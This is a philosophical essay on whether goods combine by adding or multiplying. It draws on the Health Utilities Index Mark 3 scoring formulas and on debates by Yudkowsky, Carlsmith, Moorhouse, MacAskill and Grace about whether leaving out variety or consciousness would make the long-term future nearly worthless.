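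The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3) describes health by vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 possible states. Researchers could not ask people about all of them, so they needed a formula, which Furlong, Feeny and colleagues (1998) provided in *Multiplicative Multi-Attribute Utility Function for the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3)*. Torrance, Boyle and Horwood (1982) had already applied multi-attribute utility theory to health in *Application of Multi-Attribute Utility Theory to Measure Social Preferences for Health States*, and researchers used the first index in the series to evaluate intensive care for newborn babies.

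The preferences behind the HUI3 formula came from a random sample of people aged 16 and over in Hamilton, Ontario. Feeny, Furlong and Torrance (2018), in *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states?*, describe the interviews with 504 of them. Each person imagined living in various health states for the rest of their life. They first rated the desirability of 14 to 18 states on a scale shaped like a thermometer. Then, for four to nine of these states, they chose between living in the state for certain and taking a gamble. The gamble would lead either to perfect health or to a bad outcome, which was death or the worst state on the index. The interviewer varied the probability of perfect health until the person had no preference. If the person was indifferent at 60 per cent, the state scored 0.6 on a scale from the bad outcome (0) to perfect health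 (1).

A survey in Japan provides a clear reason for using a multiplicative formula. In *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 1,037 people in five cities. They measured the loss when one attribute falls to its worst level and the other seven stay perfect, as a share of the distance from the worst state to perfect health.

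| Attribute at its worst level | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Hearing | 46% |
| Pain | 53% |
| Speech | 54% |
| Use of the hands | 57% |
| Vision | 58% |
| Walking | 58% |
| Emotion | 61% |
| Cognition | 63% |

The eight losses add up to 450 per cent, but in a sum they would have to add up to 100. Added together, blindness and the worst level of cognition alone would put a person 21 points below the worst state on the index. A sum is therefore impossible on these figures, but the multiplicative form is not necessarily the right alternative.

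A choice between two coin tosses shows what the form implies. The first leaves a person either in perfect health or both blind and deaf. The second leaves her either blind or deaf, but not both. Each impairment has a 50 per cent chance with either coin, so the coins would be equally good if the harms of blindness and deafness added up. The Japanese formula gives perfect health a score of 1, blindness alone 0.42, deafness alone 0.54 and the two together 0.22. The first coin therefore averages 0.61 and the second 0.48.

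### What blindness costs

To calculate a score, one multiplies eight coefficients, one for the level of each attribute, and then rescales the result so that death is at 0. The SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III (HUI-Mark III)* (2025), a summary for clinicians, gives the Canadian formula:

score = 1.371 × (product of the eight coefficients) − 0.371.

A coefficient of 1 means no impairment. The Canadian coefficient for blindness is 0.61, so a blind person in otherwise perfect health scores 1.371 × 0.61 − 0.371, or about 0.47. The coefficient for the worst level of cognition is 0.42, so a person with only that impairment scores about 0.20. The Japanese formula uses 1.003 instead of 1.371 and 0.003 instead of 0.371, and its coefficients are 0.42 for blindness and 0.37 for the worst level of cognition.

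| Condition, with everything else perfect | Score | Share lost, measured from death | Share lost, measured from the worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness, Canada | 0.47 | 53% | 39% |
| Blindness, Japan | 0.42 | 58% | 58% |
| Worst cognition, Canada | 0.20 | 80% | 59% |
| Worst cognition, Japan | 0.37 | 63% | 63% |

In Canada, whether blindness removes most of the value depends on whether zero is set at death or at the worst state. The Canadian formula puts the worst state at −0.36, well below death, while the Japanese formula puts it at −0.002, so in Japan the choice of zero makes no difference. Noto and colleagues suspect that the two populations feel differently about states worse than death, but think the question needs more research. Japanese respondents also disagreed with one another. Of the 774 people whose answers the researchers used to build the formula, 226 rated the worst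 state no better than death and 548 rated it better.

The Japanese formula is almost a plain product, but the lowest coefficient for any single attribute is 0.37, so someone with only one severe impairment still keeps at least a third of the value of perfect health. One can therefore believe that the parts of health multiply without believing that losing one of them reduces the value of the whole to zero.

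The formula also implies that sight is worth very different amounts to different people. It is worth 0.58 to someone in otherwise perfect health, but only two or three thousandths to someone at the worst level of the other seven attributes. The smaller figure seems doubtful. It comes from multiplying many low coefficients, and nobody reported it after imagining such a person. Somebody who is deaf, in severe pain and unable to walk might care a great deal about being able to see a face or a window. The figure is therefore weak evidence for organic unities, though a defender might welcome it as a measured case of a good that is nearly worthless without others.

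### How far to trust the scores

The formulas predict answers that the researchers did not use to build them. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) compares calculated scores with directly measured ones for 73 states and reports an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The Japanese figure was 0.74 for 53 states. But many of those 53 states are common in the general population, and for mild impairments a product and a sum hardly differ. The Japanese formula gives 0.912 for the mildest problems with vision and walking together, while subtracting the two separate losses from 1 gives 0.910. Agreement about states like these is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone loses an ability completely.

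The larger losses in the Japanese table also depend on how the researchers converted thermometer ratings into gamble scores. They fitted a curve to three states that had both kinds of score. For one group of respondents, the curve raises a rating of 0.35 to about 0.46. A different curve would change the loss assigned to blindness.

Respondents may also have exaggerated the importance of whatever caught their attention. In Hamilton, half of them said afterwards that they had concentrated on two of the eight attributes, and another 21 per cent on three. Pain was especially important to 49 per cent of people and speech to only 7 per cent. A card that describes seven perfect attributes and one terrible one naturally draws attention to the terrible one. Someone who has been blind for twenty years thinks about many other things, and might accept only a much smaller risk of death for a chance to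 see.

Another index, the EQ-5D, scores answers about five aspects of health with a formula that mainly adds. *Review and Critique of Health Related Multi Attribute Utility Instruments* (Richardson, McKie and Bariola, 2011) reproduces the formula. Extreme pain subtracts 0.386 and being confined to bed subtracts 0.314, but the formula also subtracts 0.35 once if any problem is at its worst level. Extreme pain therefore lowers a healthy person's score by 0.736, but lowers the score of a person already confined to bed by only 0.386. Even this formula needs an extra term because the losses do not simply add up. The EQ-5D gives extreme pain alone a score of 0.26, while the Japanese HUI3 gives its most severe pain 0.47. The questions, countries and methods differ, so one can't attribute the gap to the form of the equation. Richardson and colleagues conclude that some of the scores in use, and possibly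 many, are invalid.

Even accurate scores would not measure intrinsic or final value. Feeny and colleagues report that 89 per cent of people gave a lot of weight in their scoring to being able to look after themselves, 76 per cent to the effect on family life and about 60 per cent to being able to do their jobs. Much of the 0.53 that blindness takes off the Canadian score may therefore reflect the loss of things that sight makes possible. A society that built its streets, books and workplaces for blind people might reduce that loss without restoring anyone's sight. To find the value of seeing itself, one would have to imagine a blind person who had lost none of these other things.

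The interviewers did exclude some effects by telling people to assume that their income, friends and family would stay the same. This made the answers easier to interpret, but it also means we can't tell from the survey whether health is worth more to a person with friends than to a person without any. The survey measures only how the values of different parts of health depend on each other in one's own life, with everything else unchanged. Nobody in Hamilton or Japan was asked to value a society whose members were all healthy but had no friends.

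## A future without boredom: does one omission lose most of the value?

Health scores measure losses within one person's life. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, asks what would be lost if a good were missing from the entire future. He imagines a mind that can arrange everything within its reach and has almost all human values, but not our dislike of repetition. He thinks it would spend the rest of time replaying one excellent experience.

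He gives two more examples. A mind might want the feelings that people most enjoy without caring whether those feelings are about anything real. It would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery when it had done neither. Another mind might value everything people value except conscious experience. It would make real discoveries, but no one would consciously enjoy them.

Yudkowsky thinks that each of these futures would be worth almost nothing. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, so his objection is not that these futures are unfamiliar. He thinks that some omissions, though not all, would each remove almost all the value. If he is right, even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of the complete future, with extinction otherwise, may be better than a guarantee of any of the three.

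### Leaving something out of a goal

Yudkowsky claims that whatever a powerful agent leaves out of its goals tends to disappear completely. Suppose that a varied hour of enjoyment takes 1 per cent more energy to produce than a repeated one. An agent that wants as many enjoyable hours as possible and does not care about variety will produce no varied hours. Yudkowsky also claims that a future with no variety is worth almost nothing. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that losing variety would remove only about a fifth of the future's value.

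Only the claim about value concerns parts and wholes, and boredom is not a clean test of it because, as in the case of Ana's evenings, endless repetition also rules out much knowledge, love and progress. The future therefore lacks several goods, not just variety. Yudkowsky's account of boredom also makes variety hard to separate from learning. He accepts some repetition, such as breathing or always changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. Roughly, he thinks an activity becomes boring when it no longer teaches us anything. Playing the same level of a video game forever is boring, and changing the colour of a few pixels each time would not help.

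A cleaner test is to consider a civilisation whose history repeats exactly every ten thousand years. In each cycle people make discoveries, fall in love, write symphonies and bring up children. They enjoy their lives, and their days are as varied as ours. Then everything disappears, and new people live the same lives again. Only variety between the cycles is missing. If that omission makes a long future nearly worthless, almost all the value of a million cycles must lie in the first few.

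This is difficult to accept when we consider the suffering in a cycle. If each history contains a famine, the millionth famine seems as bad as the first. It is hard to see why people's suffering in that cycle should count in full if their happiness counts for nothing. If only good things lost their value through repetition, a single person's toothache would make the millionth cycle of a very happy history worse than nothing.

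Yudkowsky may still be right that replaying a single moment forever would be worth very little. But his judgement is more convincing in that case because knowledge, friendship and progress are missing too.

### People who would not miss it

In an essay on who can be trusted with control of the future, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that many people do not share Yudkowsky's judgements. A decent number would be content with a future of perfect experiences repeated over and over, or with experience machines, which give people wonderful experiences that have no connection to reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends hold these views, though he admits that his social circle is unusual. He also knows people who doubt that consciousness is so closely tied to moral importance, but he considers that view more fringe.

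Disagreement does not show that Yudkowsky is wrong, but it matters here because he offers little else in support of his claim about value. He says that a full defence would take more than a day to summarise, and most of the background he mentions concerns why other minds would not share our values. For example, he argues that evolution happened to give people a desire for novelty for its own sake, and that most possible minds would lack it. That could be true whether losing novelty would remove 20 per cent of the future's value or 99 per cent.

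Moore thought that a person who spends eternity enjoying an illusion has something greatly inferior to the real thing, but that such enjoyment still contains great goods. Someone who takes the same view of a mind that only feels as if it has helped a friend will think that a future without contact with reality has lost a lot, though not nearly everything. Yudkowsky's version seems worse partly because it is also repetitive, and the mind's feeling of constant novelty is false.

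### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They rate futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, meaning the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5. They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it. Everyone is wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. People can choose among many cultures, science advances safely, and animals suffer very little.

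This future seems to have plenty of friendship, enjoyment, knowledge, freedom and variety, so one might expect it to score close to 1. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Moorhouse and MacAskill's intuitions strongly favour common-sense utopia, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken.

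One of their reasons is that people often fail to notice grave moral flaws. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often not even the victims thought these wrong. A future society could make equally serious mistakes without anyone in it being discontented. It might treat conscious digital minds as property, or consist almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as happy as possible.

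Moorhouse and MacAskill's clearest example of a present flaw is factory farming. Tens of billions of animals live in misery every year, and they think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. Simple addition can explain how one flaw could cause such an enormous loss. If the human gains are worth +100 and the animals' suffering −90, the total is +10, even though human friendship and knowledge are worth as much as before. The claim about the missing element requires that friendship and knowledge themselves be worth less, or combine less well, when another good is absent.

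### Multiplying the factors

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's product model, one omission could lose most of the value. If happiness, autonomy and diversity are among the factors, a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. The table compares the product of five factors with their average, which is an equally weighted sum.

| Levels of the five factors | Average | Product |
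|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| All at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Four at 1 and one at 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Four at 1 and one at 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how rare good futures are under this rule by letting each of five factors take any level between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely and the factors independent. The expected value of the future is then about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth about 0.48.

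If 0.48 is the best feasible value, only about 1.5 per cent of these futures reach half of it. But if a future's value is the average of the same five random levels, about 69 per cent of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile. Great futures are rare in the model mainly because it multiplies the levels, so their rarity is not evidence that multiplying is correct.

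The figure of 0.33 for five factors at 0.8 is also easy to misread. If one factor is at 0.8 and the other four are perfect, that factor lowers the value by 20 per cent in a product but by only 4 per cent in an average. Suppose instead we agree that each of five flaws would lower the value by 20 per cent if it were the only one. Adding up the five losses leaves nothing, while multiplying leaves 33 per cent. So when we have already agreed on the loss from each flaw alone, multiplying leaves more value than adding up the losses.

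We therefore need to know how much value each flaw removes by itself, which the product model does not provide. Giving an absent good a factor of 0 already assumes that its absence destroys all the value. The Japanese health formula was almost a pure product, yet its lowest factor for complete loss of an ability was 0.37. Variety could also multiply with the other goods and have a factor of, say, 0.7 when it is absent.

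Moorhouse and MacAskill present the model as plausible but do not claim to have proved it. They compare it with the distribution of wealth, in which people who do well on every contributing factor, including luck, end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. But education and luck are causes of wealth, and the fact that causes often combine by multiplying is no reason to think that things good for their own sake do.

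They also point out that total utilitarianism, the view that we should add up everyone's well-being, is multiplicative, because the total equals the number of people times their average well-being. Even a vast population is therefore worth almost nothing if the average is close enough to zero. This is correct, but it doesn't involve organic unities, because each person's well-being counts the same however many others there are. It also doesn't settle whether friendship multiplies with knowledge.

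### Views that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue from size, and this argument works best if value does add up. They call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures come close to the best feasible one on that view, and "easygoing" if many do. Suppose value is proportional to the resources people put to good use. Human civilisation could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. In one illustration, they put common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on such a view.

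They also think the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others. As a hint of how good experiences might become, they quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. In a survey they cite, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is some evidence that experiences differ greatly in intensity, though an experience twice as intense need not be twice as good.

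If the value humanity can add has a ceiling, a modest future could come close to the best. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a ceiling creates a problem once we include bad things. Suppose goods and bads have separate ceilings, each low enough that one solar system of happiness or misery would get halfway to it. A civilisation that fills every star system in reach would then fail to be mostly great if it used just one part in 10²² of its resources for something bad, because that amounts to a solar system of misery.

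The alternative is to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling. This makes the view easygoing, but it has an odd implication. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of misery and a million of joy, which together are worth nothing. Adding one happy solar system would make it a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this very strange and conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

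Even if they are right, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 because it is small and uses its resources imperfectly, not because it lacks one of the goods people usually list. On the view that gives it this score, regions of space contribute to the total separately, so a galaxy without friendship doesn't reduce the value of its neighbours. Losing friendship could lower common-sense utopia's score by at most 0.0001, which is all the value it has on their scale. To say that a future without friendship has lost most of its worth, we have to compare it with an equally large future with friendship, not with the best feasible one.

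### Small errors

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of extinction), doubts that Yudkowsky's examples show that value is fragile. Each example removes something completely, which she says implies little about smaller changes. By the same reasoning, one could call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose doesn't look typically human. But computer programs that learn from many photographs hardly ever produce a face without a nose. She thinks leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they try to write down human values from memory. She asks for an example of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and whether it would be a disaster if an artificial intelligence cared a little more about satisfaction, compared with joy, than it should.

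Grace is mainly interested in what an artificial intelligence trained on human examples would value, so her argument doesn't challenge Yudkowsky's judgement about complete absence. It does show that we cannot infer how much value would be lost through a small shortfall from how much would be lost through a complete absence. If five factors multiply and each is at 0.95, the future keeps 77 per cent of its value, even though it would keep nothing if one were at 0. But with a hundred factors at 0.95, it keeps only 0.6 per cent. Someone who thinks that small errors are catastrophic could therefore answer Grace by finding many separate goods that all multiply, but nobody has argued for anything like a hundred.

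Carlsmith agrees with Grace that the examples are quite specific, but he adds that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. Yudkowsky has written that if we had an exact definition of worthwhile happiness and began to change it at random, the value of what an artificial intelligence created from it would fall rapidly. The best argument Carlsmith knows for this is that two standards can agree in ordinary cases and disagree in extreme ones. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. They agree about most charity, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content to leave it empty.

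Carlsmith thinks this argument, which he does not regard as airtight, may imply too much. People also differ slightly in what they value, so if slight differences were enough to ruin a future, most people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to everyone else. He doubts this and thinks a great many people would create futures far better than a worthless one.

This is a problem for the broad claim that any small change to our values ruins the future. It is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that a few particular omissions would ruin it, because few people want a future without consciousness. Boredom is a less clear case, since some of Carlsmith's friends would happily do without it.

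### Is a fragile future worth improving?

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* assumes, for the sake of argument, that the value of the future is the product of very many factors. On that assumption, we will still get most of the factors wrong after any improvement we make. We might multiply the value of the future by ten, but only from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible. The commenter concludes that we would do far more good by protecting futures in which things tend to go right without such precision.

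One of the authors replied that this is true of a hundred factors but perhaps not of five. With a hundred factors at 0.8, raising one to 1 increases the value from about 2 to 2.5 parts in ten billion. With five factors at 0.8, the same change raises the value from 0.33 to 0.41. The author added that we might improve all the factors together, or act in a future where only one is still wrong. Raising all five from 0.8 to 0.9 brings the value to 0.59. If four are already perfect and the last is at 0.1, correcting it raises the value from 0.1 to 1.

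This reply preserves the practical advice, but only if the model has enough factors to make good futures rare and few enough to make improvement worthwhile. The objection does not count against the product itself, because value might be so fragile that our efforts achieve little.

### Would curiosity bring variety back?

Another objection is that boredom would soon reappear. Any capable agent, whatever it wants, needs accurate beliefs about the world and will have to solve problems, test ideas and invent machines. So perhaps the future it creates will be full of novelty even if it does not value novelty.

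Yudkowsky answers that such an agent would explore only as much as its other goals required. Suppose an agent with a million days wants as much enjoyment as possible. It could spend 10,000 days looking for a better experience and the remaining 990,000 repeating the best one it found. If that experience is 2 per cent better than the one it began with, the search increases its total enjoyment, because 990,000 × 1.02 is about 1,010,000, more than the million it would have had without searching. But the agent still spends 99 per cent of its future on repetition. An agent that cares about novelty for its own sake would keep exploring after the search had stopped being useful.

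The answer is convincing for an agent with a fixed and fairly simple goal. An agent that constantly faced new problems might have to keep learning, so its history could be quite varied. Whether that variety would be worth anything depends on whether anyone experienced it.

### From one state of mind to a whole civilisation

Philosophers' best examples of goods that depend on each other for their value come from single states of mind or single lives. Being aware of a beautiful thing is worth much more than the thing and a neutral awareness are separately, and knowledge may be worth little to a person who does not care about it. Nobody infers that one person's knowledge is worth less because a stranger takes no pleasure in her own. For a whole future, the product model could multiply the levels of goods within each life or multiply their average levels across the population.

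Suppose each life either has or lacks each of five equally important goods, and a future in which every life has all five is worth 100.

| Future | Goods add up | Goods multiply within each life | Average levels multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life lacks variety | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| One life in five lacks variety | 96 | 80 | 80 |
| Every life lacks one good, with a fifth of lives lacking each | 80 | 0 | 33 |

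The middle row shows that the loss depends heavily on whether a good is missing from every life or only from some. If a fifth of the population lives without variety, the future keeps at least 80 per cent of its value on every rule. Under the average-level rule, the future loses all its value only if a good is missing from every life.

Examples like Moore's give very little support to the right-hand column. It implies that if you lose your last friend, the music that strangers enjoy on another planet contributes slightly less to the whole. Somebody might believe this about goods that belong to a society, such as justice or a diversity of cultures, since no single life contains them, but this would need its own examples. For instance, a society's injustice might spoil the value of its art, or it might just be very bad and leave the art as good as it was.

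Multiplication within each life has better support, and if it is correct, a future in which every life lacks the same good has no value. But the examples that support it involve particular pairs of goods. Five goods form ten pairs, and the strongest examples, from hybrid theories of well-being, cover only the four pairs that include enjoyment. If only enjoyment is necessary for the rest, a future without variety keeps three-quarters of its value, as a life without knowledge did. Multiplying all five goods together assumes that variety is also necessary for friendship, knowledge and freedom, but a single afternoon with a friend does not seem to need variety at all.

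A man with severe amnesia might enjoy the same walk and the same conversation every morning as if they were new. Few people would say that his life is worth almost nothing, or that his doctors should offer him a treatment with a 2 per cent chance of a full recovery and a 98 per cent chance of death. This suggests that a life can lack variety, and even lose knowledge as well, without losing nearly all its value.

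Yudkowsky could answer that the man lives among people who remember him and whose own days differ, while in the future Yudkowsky describes, nobody remembers anything new. This difference is real. A world in which no one had ever heard music would lose more than the sum of what individual deaf people miss, because it would have no composers, songs or friendships formed in choirs. But these are losses of other goods that depend on music, and they do not show that the remaining goods are worthless.

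### Consciousness

A future without consciousness is much more likely to lack nearly all value than a future without boredom. Enjoyment and the awareness of beauty both require consciousness. Something could behave like a friend without being conscious, but it would not care about anyone. Yudkowsky's unconscious optimiser might still make discoveries, in the sense of storing true statements about the world. Moore thought that knowledge had little or no value by itself, and knowledge that nobody is aware of having seems worth even less.

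A plain sum can explain this loss without organic unities. Suppose that a future's value is the sum of 25 points each for enjoyment, felt love, conscious understanding and the awareness of beauty. Consciousness is part of each of these goods, so without it all four terms are 0. The claim about the missing element is about taking away one good and keeping the others in full, which we cannot do with consciousness.

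The loss is also limited to the beings that are not conscious. If half of a civilisation's members were unconscious machines, those machines would contribute little or no value themselves, but the lives of the other half would be just as good.

There are reasons to doubt that the loss would be total. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore at one point judged a beautiful world without minds better than an ugly one, and Carlsmith's acquaintances who doubt the importance of consciousness might value what the optimiser achieved. Yudkowsky is not sure that an unconscious mind could do all these things. If every mind capable of real discoveries must be conscious, nobody could create the future he describes, but he could still be right about its value.

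A future without boredom is different because people could still be conscious in it. Someone who never tires of one quartet hears it, enjoys it and may love the person listening beside her. Variety might make her life much better, but her life would already have value without it.
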